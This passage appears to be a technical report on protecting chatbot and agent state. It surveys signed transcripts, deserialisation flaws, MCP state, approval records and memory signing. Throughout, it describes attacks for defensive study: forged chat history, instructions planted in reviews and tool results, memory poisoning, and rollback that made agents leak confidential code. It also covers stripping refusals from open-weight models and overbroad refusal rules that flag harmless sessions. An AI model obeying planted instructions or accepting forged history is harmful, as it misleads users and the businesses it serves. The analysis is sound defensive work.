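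Response chaining also makes replay possible again, which server-side sessions had largely prevented. A session identifier always leads to the current record, as does an OpenAI conversation identifier. In a chain, however, each response has its own identifier, which leads to the conversation as it stood at that point. OpenAI presents this as a feature because it lets developers fork conversations. But if the shop accepts the identifier from the browser, a customer could send an old one and return to the conversation as it was before the chatbot confirmed a refund. A shop that doesn't want forks can keep the latest identifier on its own server. In any case, it should check its order database, not the chat, to see whether it has already paid a refund.

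### Retention and dependence on one provider

Many business customers don't want the provider to keep their conversations. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after answering a request. Storing conversations conflicts with this, and OpenAI excludes its Conversations API from such agreements. The Responses API is eligible for them, with limitations, and a developer who turns storage off can send the history and the encrypted reasoning with each request.

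Anthropic also excludes message threads from its zero-retention agreements, even though threads stay in memory and last at most an hour after their last use. The API lets a customer with such an agreement create a thread, but doing so counts as choosing to leave that data outside the agreement. A single developer trying to speed up a chatbot could therefore break a promise their company has made to its own clients. Organisations that have enabled Anthropic's safeguards for US health data get an error if they try to use threads.

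Some of Anthropic's customers can't avoid retention by sending the history themselves. Anthropic keeps conversations with its most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for 30 days unless it expressly authorises an exception. It may also keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them.

Providers have safety reasons to examine more than one request at a time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while OpenAI's existing safeguards for zero-retention customers evaluate each one separately. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to strengthen safeguards across interactions without breaking the zero-retention promise.

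A deletion period can also change after the customer has agreed to it. Responding to data demands from *The New York Times*, OpenAI said that it removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. A shop that needs to guarantee deletion therefore depends on the provider's legal obligations as well as its settings.

Storage also ties the developer to one company, since an OpenAI conversation identifier doesn't work with Anthropic's or Google's API. A developer who wants to switch to another company's model partway through a conversation needs a separate copy of the history. Developers who stay with one provider may still lose access to stored conversations. OpenAI's *Threads* marks the endpoints for an earlier kind of stored conversation as deprecated, so developers who built on them should expect to move. Anthropic's threads aren't available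 through Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google manages.

Developers also lose some control over the content. OpenAI's migration guide recommends sending earlier items back manually when developers need to manage or trim the context themselves. A shop that removes card numbers from old messages or writes its own summaries would need to do this.

### When the provider's own record is in dispute

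So far the provider has been the party everyone trusts to keep the record. But a provider can change its own database, and it may have a reason to if a conversation becomes evidence against it. *VCT* (Xing, Li et al., 2026) addresses this problem. It cites *Raine v. OpenAI* and a similar lawsuit against Character Technologies. In both, the plaintiffs submitted complete conversation records as evidence that a chatbot had contributed to harm. In a criminal case, *United States v. Rinderknecht*, investigators used the defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent. In all three cases, the court had to rely on ordinary evidence that the records were genuine, such as a seized device, or assume that nobody had altered the platform's logs.

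A MAC would not help the court, because anyone able to check the tag could also have made it. If only the provider had the key, the court would have to trust the provider's report of the result. If the user had the key too, either of them could have made a matching tag. A digital signature avoids this, since the court can check it with the public key alone.

The provider's signature alone isn't enough, because a dishonest provider could alter the record and sign the new version. Xing and colleagues therefore require the user to sign as well. Neither side can then replace the record without the other's private key, or later deny having approved it.

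Their design, Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), treats each question and answer as one unit and links the units into a chain:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *Q*ᵢ ∥ *A*ᵢ ∥ model settings ∥ file details ∥ time)

*Q*ᵢ and *A*ᵢ are the question and answer, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous unit (all zeros for the first). Changing an early answer changes every later hash. The formula doesn't mark where the question ends and the answer begins, so an implementation would need an unambiguous encoding, which WordPress lacked in 2008.

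Conversations branch when a user edits a question or asks for a new answer. VCT keeps the original chain and starts a second one from the same point. It combines the last hash of every branch in a Merkle tree, which hashes items in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains. A second tree combines the roots of all the user's conversations into one account root, which both parties sign. To prove that a conversation is one of 1,024 covered by a signed account root, the provider has to supply only about ten neighbouring hashes, which keeps the other conversations private.

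After each new answer, the server computes the new account root, signs it and sends it to the user's device with the hashes needed to check it. The device confirms that the change starts from the last root it accepted, recalculates the new root and adds its own signature. It needs to keep only the latest root and signatures and some key material, not the conversations. A user's devices can also compare their signed roots. If the provider has shown them incompatible histories, the two signed roots are evidence of it.

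When a user deletes a conversation, the server can remove the text, but the account tree keeps a hash of the old root and the time of deletion. The record therefore still shows that a conversation existed.

Xing and colleagues built a prototype in Python and measured it on a laptop processor. The times below exclude the model, the network and the disk:

| Test account | Adding, branching or deleting | Merging changes from several devices |
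|---|---|---|
| 20 conversations, very short text | 1.7–1.8 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 100 conversations, very short text | 6.8–7.4 ms | 18.5 ms |
| 20 conversations, about 21 KB per question and answer | 8.5–9.1 ms | 58.3 ms |

These delays are small compared with the seconds a model may take to answer. In the test with realistic text, the hashes and signatures took up 20,896 bytes, or 0.9% of the size of the conversations. The tests covered no more than 100 conversations. The overhead would probably be higher for an account used for years, because the server has to keep records of past states.

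The security argument is less settled than the measurements. The threat model allows for both dishonest users and dishonest providers, but the paper's discussion of its limits calls the participants "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the protocol while trying to learn what they can. That assumption would exclude the dishonest provider that VCT is supposed to catch. The design also leaves out key replacement and recovery from a stolen key. All of a user's devices derive the same signing key, so a thief who obtained it could approve false records in the user's name.

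VCT comes closer than ordinary storage to recording what was said, because it adds a question only after the server has returned an answer. A developer could not add invented examples to it as replies. The signatures show that the provider presented the answer as its model's, but not that the model produced it or that the answer was correct.

Users can share part of a conversation as a separate chain with both signatures, which the recipient can check without contacting the provider. The check reveals any change made after signing but not what the user left out beforehand, so a genuine excerpt can still mislead the recipient.

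Xing and colleagues point out that VCT is designed to prevent users from later denying what they wrote, whereas some messaging protocols are designed to allow it. This is a drawback for users, since someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a crime may not want to sign the question. The two signatures also can't protect a court if the user and the provider agree on a false history, because both can sign it. The security analysis does not cover such collusion.

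## Saved state in agent frameworks

An agent needs more than the conversation stored by the provider to continue its work. An agent is a program in which a model chooses an action, such as calling a tool, and reads the result before choosing the next, often for many steps. If the lamp shop's returns agent has to wait overnight for a manager to approve a refund, its software must save the agent's progress. Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, usually save this state in the developer's own files and databases, though some of it may stay in the browser.

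| Saved state | Where it is | Who may be able to change it | What a changed entry could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message history | The browser or the shop's database | The customer, if it is in the browser, or anyone with access to the database | The model relies on a reply it never gave |
| Checkpoint (a saved copy of a task in progress) | A file or database | Anyone who can write to the store | The agent repeats or skips a step, or loading the checkpoint runs an attacker's code |
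| Long-term memory | Files or a database | The agent, the shop's staff and, indirectly, anyone whose text the agent reads | The agent behaves wrongly in later conversations |
| Tool descriptions and results | The tool's server, then the message history | The tool's operator and the authors of any text it returns | The model follows instructions hidden in them |
| Pending approval | A database or the browser | Anyone who can edit the record | The agent does something nobody approved |

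On a website, the main worry was tampering by the user. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) lists other parties who could rewrite an agent's history, including intruders in the software between the application and the model, and anyone who can write to memory shared by several agents.

An agent also saves much of what it reads, so an attacker can get text into its memory without accessing the database. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this in-band abuse and distinguishes it from out-of-band tampering, in which someone changes the stored data directly. Tags and signatures can detect such changes, but an agent that saves a misleading web page will tag it like any other memory.

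### Messages the browser sends back

Some chat frameworks keep the message list in the browser and send it to the developer's server with each new message, as the vulnerable chatbot plugins did. Since 2025, Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building chat pages, has included a function that checks whether returned messages have the expected structure, including the inputs and outputs of tools. This check catches malformed messages but can miss a forged reply that has the right structure, so the developer still has to find out who wrote each message.

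A chatbot plugin's server should accept only the customer's own messages from the browser. This rule is harder to apply to an agent because some of its tools may run in the browser, for example to let the customer pick a delivery date. The browser then has to send the tools' results to the server.

| What the browser sends | What the server should do |
|---|---|
| A new user message | Accept it as the customer's words |
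| Earlier messages | Ignore them and load its own copy, or check a tag that covers the whole list |
| The result of a tool that ran on the server | Ignore it and use the stored result |
| The result of a tool that runs in the browser | Accept it only if the agent is waiting for that result, and treat it as the customer's claim |
| An approval | Match it to the stored action and check that this person may approve it |

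### Checkpoints that rebuild objects

LangGraph, a framework for multi-step agents, saves checkpoints so that a task can resume after a pause or crash. In November 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* reported that LangGraph's default serialiser, which saves and rebuilds the program's objects, could run an attacker's code when loading data saved in one of its modes. The attacker first had to get the application to save harmful data in that mode.

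The flaw affected versions of the langgraph-checkpoint library before 3.0. According to Docker's copy of the advisory, *CVE-2025-64439*, version 3.0 fixed it by no longer rebuilding custom objects from data saved in that mode.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (June 2026) describes a second flaw in the same serialiser. The serialiser could still rebuild objects that the application didn't expect, and so might run code, but only if someone had altered the saved checkpoint in the database. The advisory calls this a "defense-in-depth issue" because the attacker would already have broken through another layer of protection.

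LangChain, a related framework, had a similar problem. It marks its own saved objects with an internal label. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664*, published on 23 December 2025, explains that LangChain did not distinguish this label from the same label in a user's data, so when it loaded the data again, it treated the user's text as one of its own objects. The same bytes in WordPress's cookie could also be read in two ways.

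NIST's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists the affected versions as those before 0.3.81 and those from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. Sources differ on the flaw's severity. NIST rates its impact as high on confidentiality but low on integrity, and GitLab's title mentions only the theft of secrets. In its own *CVE-2025-68664*, Red Hat rates the flaw critical for its products and says that remote attackers could run code.

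These flaws have the same cause as the ViewState attacks, because the saved data could influence which objects the program built. A MAC would have helped only with the June 2026 flaw, where the attacker changes a checkpoint after the application saves it. In the other two cases, the application itself saves the attacker's data, so it would have given that data a valid MAC. A loader that builds only plain values, or objects from a short list of expected types, protects against all three.

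### Sessions in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how an AI application, acting as the client, calls tools on an MCP server. In the November 2025 version, a server contacted over HTTP could give the client a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance describes two ways to misuse a stolen or guessed identifier. An attacker could act as the client if the server checked nothing else. If several servers shared a message queue, the attacker might also add harmful content to it, which another server would deliver to the real client.

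The guidance therefore forbids servers from using sessions for authentication. A server that requires a login must verify every request. Session identifiers must be unpredictable, and the server should store session data under both the user's ID and the session identifier. The server takes the user's ID from the verified access token, so an attacker who guesses another user's session identifier still can't reach that user's data.

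The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which the two sides used to exchange once at the start of a session, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) justifies the change on the grounds that any machine can now answer any request, much as Fielding argued for stateless servers.

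Applications can still keep state on the server. The announcement's example is keeping track of a shopping basket, the same problem that led to cookies. One tool creates the basket and returns an identifier, called a handle. The model then passes the handle as an ordinary argument when it calls another tool to add an item. The announcement argues that this is often more powerful than a hidden session, because the model can combine handles from different tools and pass them between steps.

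However, a handle that the model can read may end up in a saved conversation or a request to another company's tool. Instructions hidden in a web page could also make the model use a different handle. The server therefore has to check on every call that the logged-in user owns the basket the handle refers to, just as a shop has to check who owns an order. MCP no longer has a request for listing long-running tasks because, without sessions, a server couldn't safely limit the list to one client's tasks.

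Akamai, a security company, says that the revision eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, but leaves developers responsible for building critical security boundaries.

### State that an MCP client carries back

Sometimes a tool needs an answer from the user before it can finish. Since the July revision, an MCP server ends the request with a question and can attach text called `requestState`, which only the server is supposed to interpret. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer and the unchanged text. Like an early cookie, this text lets the server continue without storing anything.

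The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, points out that a server can also send this text without a question. A busy server can do this to suspend the work and let the client resume it later.

In the release announcement's example, the server prompts the user with "Delete 3 files?" The `requestState` is encoded but not protected, and it decodes to a step number and the names of three files. If a real server used such a list without checking it, a client could change the list after the user had agreed, and the server would delete different files.

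Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat `requestState` as if an attacker controlled it. If `requestState` affects authorisation, access to resources or the application's decisions, the server must protect its integrity, for example with HMAC. A server may omit this protection only if tampering could cause nothing worse than a failed request.

The specification recommends that the protected text include the user, a short expiry time and the request it belongs to, in order to limit replay. As with a credit balance in a cookie, the server still has to keep its own record of anything that is allowed to happen only once.

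The official Python library applies most of these rules by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, it encrypts and authenticates the text, makes it expire after 10 minutes, and ties it to the user, the server and the exact arguments of the call. The text doesn't name the algorithm that protects it, so a client can't choose a weaker check the way senders could with some JWT libraries. The client gets the same error message whichever check fails, and only the server's log records the reason.

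The default settings suit a server that runs as a single process. The library generates a key when the process starts, so state from before a restart, or from another machine, fails the check. A service on several machines has to supply a shared key of at least 32 bytes. If the connection has no login, the library can't tie the state to a user.

### Approvals for one exact action

Many agents ask a person before they take a risky step. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, can pause before a tool call and let the developer save the task until someone approves or rejects the call.

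Suppose the returns agent asks a manager to approve a $40 refund on order 1042. If the saved record contains only "refund approved", anyone who can change the amount or order number before the agent resumes can obtain a different refund. Even without tampering, an agent that restarts from an old checkpoint could reuse the approval and pay twice. The approval should therefore apply only to the exact tool and arguments the manager approved, and the system should accept it only once.

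| What the agent tries to do | If the record says only "refund approved" | If the approval covers this exact refund, once |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 on order 1042 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refund $400 on order 1042 | Allowed | Refused |
| Refund $40 on order 1043 | Allowed | Refused |
| Refund $40 on order 1042 a second time | Allowed | Refused |

The manager also has to see what the system will do, so the approval screen should show the stored arguments. If it shows the model's summary instead, and the summary is wrong, the manager may approve a refund of $40 when the stored call is for $400.

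MCP's Python library ties a user's answer to the exact call but doesn't limit it to one use. Jin and colleagues' system, ElephantAgent, does both, but for changes to the agent's own state rather than for refunds. When a user edits one of the agent's instruction files, the approval records the file's exact contents before and after the edit. The system checks that the file now matches the approved version, includes the change in its next update and then clears the approval.

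Limiting an approval to one use is harder when the action happens outside the system. If the shop's server crashes after the payment company has sent a refund but before the shop has recorded it, the agent may send the refund again. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest idempotency keys, which are unique strings. The shop sends a key with the refund request so the payment company can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

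### Signed changes to memory

Long-term memory has to change as an agent learns. Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, describes a system that gives each memory a weight, which affects how often the agent retrieves it. Later outcomes count as +1 if the memory helped and −1 if it didn't, and the system updates the weight from their sum:

*w*′ = *w* × exp(0.2 × tanh(Σ*r*))

Here *w* is the old weight, *w*′ is the new one and Σ*r* is the sum of the outcomes. The system keeps the result between 0.1 and 3. One good outcome raises a memory's weight from 1 to about 1.165.

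If the database stored only the new weight, nobody could distinguish a legitimate update from an intruder's edit. MutMem therefore signs each change. It first computes a hash:

*t* = H(label ∥ company ∥ memory ∥ old weight ∥ new weight ∥ *μ*)

The label identifies the hash's purpose, and *μ* is the hash of this change's entry in the memory's history. That hash also covers the previous entry. The system then signs *t* with a private key. Because *t* identifies the company and the memory, nobody can reuse the signature for another company or memory. The input includes the length of the company's name, and the other fields have fixed lengths, so the input can be parsed in only one way.

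In Saidi's tests, the system rejected direct edits and signatures copied from other memories, and it detected changes made inside the database. Across 20 signed changes, the median time was 4.865 milliseconds, and each change used about 966 bytes on average. Saidi measured this on one machine and didn't test an unsigned version, so the figures don't show how much of the time was due to the signatures. *MutMem-V2* (2026) specifies the data formats precisely enough for others to write their own checking software. Two implementations in different programming languages gave the same results on all 72 structural and cryptographic test cases.

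A memory can carry a valid signature and still be false. Saidi added 500 passages written to mislead the model on 100 questions, and the system accepted them all as properly authorised. A separate detector then labelled them as likely poison. Misleading passages appeared among the top five results for 94 of the 100 questions when the system didn't use these labels, and for none when it did. Using the labels also raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 65%. But Saidi had tuned the detector on the same passages, so it might do worse against unfamiliar ones.

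Like any signing scheme, MutMem also depends on keeping its private key secret.

### Old memory that still verifies

An attacker can replay signed memory, just as they can replay a signed cookie. In a test by Jin and colleagues, an organisation's instructions first allowed an agent to send code to an outside review service, but later prohibited this for confidential code. The attacker then restored a complete older copy of the agent's saved state, including the earlier instructions. Checks for forgery or malicious content had little to detect because the copy contained neither.

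The unprotected agent sent confidential code to the outside service in all 10 trials. An agent with a signature on every memory did the same, because the old signatures were still valid. Another defence stored hashes of the approved tool descriptions, but the attacker had restored the old hashes along with everything else. Each of the five existing defences that Jin and colleagues tested failed in at least seven of the 10 trials.

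ElephantAgent prevents this by keeping a record of the latest state on other machines. Before each query, it hashes the agent's tool descriptions, instructions, conversation and protected notes. It then fetches the latest approved hash from the other machines and stops if the two hashes differ. The request includes a new random number, which the signed reply must repeat, so an attacker can't reuse an old reply. After the query, ElephantAgent records the new hash on the other machines before it updates its own files. If it crashes in between, it can identify the current version on restart.

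No confidential code leaked in the 10 rollback trials, and another 140 attempts to defeat the mechanism itself failed. The design relies on special processors that isolate the checking software from the rest of the machine.

MutMem wasn't in this comparison, but it probably has the same weakness. An older copy of its whole database would contain a complete chain of valid signatures, so a checker without a record of a later entry couldn't tell that the copy was old.

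On coding tasks, ElephantAgent took 2% to 7% longer than the unprotected agent, or 0.6 to 1 second more per task, after adjustment for variation in the model's own speed. The delay grows with the amount of saved state because the software hashes all of it each time. In a separate test, a step took 45 milliseconds with 733 KB of state and 97 milliseconds with 2,911 KB, compared with about 22 milliseconds without protection. Jin and colleagues suggest hashing only the new part of the conversation to reduce the delay.

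The check doesn't stop harmful text that enters in the normal way. When a tool returned a malicious notice, ElephantAgent recorded it as a legitimate part of the conversation in all 10 trials. Another model then used the saved history to identify the step at which the notice had appeared, and ElephantAgent restored the state from the step before. Restoring that state also discards any legitimate changes made after it, so the user has to apply them again.

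ElephantAgent stops when it can't complete its check, so an attacker who blocks its connection to the other machines can keep it from working. An attacker who deletes its saved files can end the current session, and the user then has to approve the starting state again.

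## What a genuine history leaves unsettled in multi-turn safety

A valid tag on a conversation shows that someone with the key produced it and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the content is true, harmless or safe to act on. Suppose the lamp shop's chatbot mistakenly tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 90 days instead of 30. If the shop tags that reply, the tag will match at every later turn, and the model may keep relying on its own mistake. A stronger tag wouldn't prevent this, so the shop has to look up the policy in its own records before approving a refund, as it does with prices.

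### Genuine conversations that lead to harm

Some conversations move step by step from harmless requests to one the model would have refused at the start. Nobody has forged anything, so a tag on the whole history still matches.

A genuine tool result can also contain instructions planted by someone else, for example in a customer review on a product page. The tool has returned the page accurately, so a tag on the result would protect the planted instructions along with the rest of the page.

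Newer models follow such instructions less often. The agency Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that prompt injection in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against that model and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Even the lower rate matters if an attacker can try many times.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Whoever runs one can write the whole history and, if the software requires a tag, make a valid one. The check then works correctly but restrains nobody, because that person is the authorised party.

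### Eight kinds of defence under the same test

In November 2026 Giovanny and colleagues compared eight kinds of defence in 3,249 sessions, using models from the Gemini, GPT and GLM families. Developers had previously tested such defences separately and under different conditions, so their results were hard to compare.

A standard session had 15 turns. The model answered four ordinary questions, and at the fifth turn the researchers introduced a false claim, such as 1 + 1 = 1. They rewrote an earlier answer in the stored history, attributed the claim to an invented source, or told the model to treat it as true. They then checked whether the model accepted the claim in its later answers.

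| Defence | Rewritten history detected | Instruction to accept the claim detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures or a ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four older prompt-injection defences | 10% | 100% | 35–50% |
| Refusing anything that looks like an override | Not tested | 100% | 40% of ordinary sessions, 100% of those with command-like wording |
| Two gates that consider where an instruction came from | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

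A larger test covered only the hash check, which caught all 126 changes to stored history on each of two models. It raised no alarms in 600 sessions with unchanged histories, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.5%.

In another 120 sessions, the researchers either spread a false claim over several harmless-looking statements or supported it with forged reasoning. No check flagged any of these sessions. The models accepted the spread-out claims in 18% to 34% of their answers, depending on the model and the number of statements, but never accepted the claims backed by forged reasoning.

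### The coverage theorem

Giovanny and colleagues explain these results with what they call a coverage theorem. They divide what the model reads into the stored history, outside content such as web pages and tool results, and the instructions in the current request. They then classify each attack by which part the attacker must change.

A hash of the stored history detects any change to it, but not an instruction on a web page, because the page leaves the earlier messages unchanged. A register of approved sources detects content whose source record is missing or forged, but not a false statement from an approved source. A false claim spread over several parts can pass every check, because each check examines one part and the claim appears only when the model combines them.

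Much of this follows from the definitions. If an attack counts as a history attack only when it needs to change the history, a check that detects every change will catch every history attack. The researchers acknowledge that their classification is complete by construction. Developers can still use it to see that adding a second check on the history does not protect against planted web pages.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker has no keys and can't change the stored hashes or the register of sources. When the researchers let an attacker replace both the history and its stored hash, the plain hash check missed all 20 attacks. A developer who expects intruders in the database should therefore use a MAC and keep its key outside the database. An attacker could still restore an old history and its old tag, as in the rollback attacks on agent memory.

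For instructions in the current request, the researchers make a broader claim, which they call informal. They argue that no check outside the model can catch every harmful instruction without also flagging some legitimate ones. They imagine two prompts that differ in wording but have the same effect on the model, and conclude that a check that doesn't run the model can't distinguish them. This is unconvincing because such a check reads the wording, which is where the two prompts differ.

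A better reason to expect mistakes is that the same sentence can be a proper instruction from the shop's developer and an attack in a customer's review, so you can't tell which it is from the wording alone. The two gates in the table did well partly because they took the source into account, but they also depended on the attack looking like an instruction. When the researchers reworded the false claim so that it no longer did, the model accepted it in 48.6% of its answers without a gate, and in 49.5% and 47.7% with the two gates.

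### How far the tests favour the conclusions

The perfect score for detecting changed histories is weak evidence, because a hash detects any change by design. Testing more sessions can reveal programming errors but can't strengthen the mathematical guarantee.

The false-alarm rates for the older defences are much less certain. Each comes from only 20 harmless sessions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 57% for the lowest rate and from 30% to 70% for the highest. The harmless sessions also used the test suite's own questions, some of which contained words that the filters treat as suspicious. A shop whose customers rarely use those words might see far fewer alarms. Three of the four defences were prevention methods, meant to make a model less likely to follow planted text, but the study scored them by how often they raised an alarm.

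The gates' result is similarly limited. None raised a false alarm, but each faced only 40 harmless sessions, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7.5%.

In other ways the test suite probably understates the value of protecting the history. The hash check stopped attacks that rewrote an earlier answer, but these rarely worked even without a defence. Gemini accepted the false claim in 0.1% to 3.6% of its answers and GLM in 2.5% to 5.6%, depending on how the researchers rewrote the history. Telling the model to accept the claim, which the hash check did not catch, worked 94.0% of the time on Gemini and 84.2% on GLM.

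But a model can reject 1 + 1 = 1 from general knowledge. That knowledge doesn't cover the lamp shop's returns policy, so a changed figure in an earlier reply could be much more persuasive. On live websites, forged replies have led many chatbots to reveal their system prompts.

The study also missed its target of keeping the checks' effect on median response time below 5%. The median rose by 11.6% on Gemini and 13.8% on GLM. Hashing takes only microseconds, so most of the increase probably came from other differences between the runs.

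### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where content came from. Software should attach it when the content arrives and store it separately, so that nothing in the content can change it. The shop could label a review as a customer's words, give it to the model as a tool result, and refuse any refund based only on that review. If the model summarises the review, the summary should keep the label, or any instructions in the review could reappear as the chatbot's own words.

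Giovanny and colleagues tested source checks that flagged all 60 items with forged source records, all 60 with forged role markers, and none of 120 genuine items. In ten scenarios based on published attack passages, a model accepted the planted falsehood in seven without a defence and in none with the full set of checks running. The passages were easy to block because they had no source record. The same passages from an approved website would have passed the checks.

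Labels help the model as well as the software around it. Kaya and colleagues found that injected prompts triggered unauthorised tasks in 0% to 25% of cases when chatbots kept content under its proper role, and in 25% to 100% when they didn't. They also built a prototype that separates what visitors post from the rest of a web page before a chatbot reads the page.

Content with an accurate label can still be false. A customer's review may be honest or malicious, and a supplier's catalogue may contain an error. Software can use the label only to determine how much the content should be able to influence.

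### Limits on actions

The shop can also limit the damage from a model that has followed a bad instruction. If its chatbot reads reviews, the shop can restrict the order lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders. The refund tool can check the order database, refuse to pay more than the customer spent and refer large refunds to a manager. These rules apply whether the model has made a mistake, followed a planted instruction or read a forged history.

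Badly designed limits can stop legitimate work. Giovanny and colleagues cite ContainmentBench, a July 2026 benchmark of agents that have already read harmful content. The agents completed the least authorised work when everything was refused, and about five times as much, the most of any method, when particular actions were blocked under a policy. In Giovanny and colleagues' own test, the simplest refusal rule flagged about a third of the model's turns in ordinary sessions and every turn after the fifth in harmless sessions with command-like wording. The gates achieved similar protection without flagging any.

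Limiting a model's actions helps less when the harm is in the answer itself. If the model gives dangerous advice at the end of a long conversation, there may be no tool call to block.

### Monitoring whole conversations

A monitor has to analyze messages together to catch gradual drift or a claim spread over many of them. This is difficult because many harmless conversations follow a similar course. A novelist and a fraudster may both ask increasingly detailed questions about how a scam works.

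Offline test results can therefore be misleading. Giovanny and colleagues cite Jun Wen Leong's 2026 study of behaviour patterns that reveal poisoned agent memory. One pattern separated attacks from normal use almost perfectly in evaluation, but in deployment it flagged nearly all harmless activity that followed the same course.

They also cite detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of planted instructions. Given one case with planted instructions and one without, these detectors would correctly pick out the case with them more than 90% of the time. Using the detectors requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that calls a commercial API doesn't have.

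When harmful conversations are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of those while flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct.

A provider with such a monitor needs a mild response to most alarms. Anthropic's safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5, for example, can pass a request to a less capable Opus model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a commentary, estimates that this happens for around 5% of a user's ordinary queries. The 5% is the share of requests that trigger the classifiers, not a measured false-alarm rate, but the commentary notes that the vast majority of requests aren't malicious.

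Published false-alarm rates for narrower detectors vary with the test. A guard model that Giovanny and colleagues used to look for harmful instructions flagged 4.5% of turns in harmless sessions with command-like wording and none in ordinary sessions. It also missed more than half of the turns that contained an attack.

Monitoring still depends on integrity. If the client has changed the history it sends, the monitor is judging a conversation that never took place.

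### Whether models recognise their own words

A model that could reliably recognise its own words might detect a forged reply without any tag. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic ran in 2025 to test whether Claude models had this ability. The researchers showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically said it was an accident.

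The researchers repeated the test, this time adding a representation of the forced word to the model's internal activity before the answer. The model then accepted the word as intentional more often, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Adding the representation after the answer had no similar effect. This suggests the models partly relied on a trace of what they had been about to say. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but Lindsey calls the introspective abilities in these experiments "highly unreliable".

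*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models were more certain of the next word when reading their own text than another model's. However, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model used a different mechanism to explicitly report inserted text, so a model may react to unfamiliar words without being able to report them. The experiments used simple prompts and models much less capable than the best ones.

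Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested newer models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between harmless options, such as two kinds of video game, and then inserted text that favoured the option the model usually rejected. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and flagged none of its own replies. With the most helpful prompting, it caught 95% of insertions in its reasoning. But warning models about possible insertions also increased false alarms.

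Recognising an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual choice without reporting anything wrong, and sometimes reported the insertion but followed it anyway.

The results became less consistent in longer transcripts. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts in which earlier replies attributed to it described serious misconduct. Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples of such misconduct for comparison, so they couldn't measure false alarms. In coding transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failures, and Opus 4.5 used hidden formatting marks left by the testing software as clues. When asked only to continue a conversation, models almost never mentioned that a reply had been replaced.

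Open-weight models did poorly in a test with higher stakes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced ten of them to begin answers to harmful requests. Where this changed whether a model refused, the models later claimed an average of 25.3% of the forced answers as intentional. The wording of the question also mattered. Three Qwen models gave different replies for forced and natural answers when asked whether they had meant the answer, but almost always said no for both when asked whether anyone had tampered with it.

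These error rates are far too high for a model's recognition of its own text to replace a MAC. A MAC reliably rejects changed messages and never flags an unchanged one, while a model can only estimate whether it would have written something. If someone changes "30 days" to "90 days" in a real reply, the rest of the sentence is still the model's own. A reply copied from another conversation would be entirely in the model's words but still a false record of the new conversation.

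A model's sensitivity to inserted text may still be useful as a warning, and Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest it could help defend against jailbreaks. But that sensitivity is also a problem for safety testers who write replies on a model's behalf, since a model that notices the insertion may behave differently.

### Open-weight models

A shop that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can use all of these defences against customers and other outsiders, because it holds the keys, labels the content and decides what the tools may do.

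None of this restrains an operator who wants to misuse the model, because they can remove the checks or change the model itself. Nguyen and colleagues edited the parameters of six open-weight models to suppress a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. The models then claimed forced and natural answers as their own at almost the same rate. An operator who removes a model's refusals in this way may also remove most of its ability to recognise forced answers.

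Additional training could make models more accurate when asked whether they had meant an answer, but the improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more likely to continue a harmful answer that someone else had started.

The remaining limits are those the operator doesn't control. Developers can try to make a model safer before they release it, though a determined operator may undo some of that work. Outside services can also keep their own checks. For example, a payment company can reject a refund that lacks valid authorisation, whichever model requested it. But if the harm lies in the text the model writes, the operator can receive that text without using anyone else's service.
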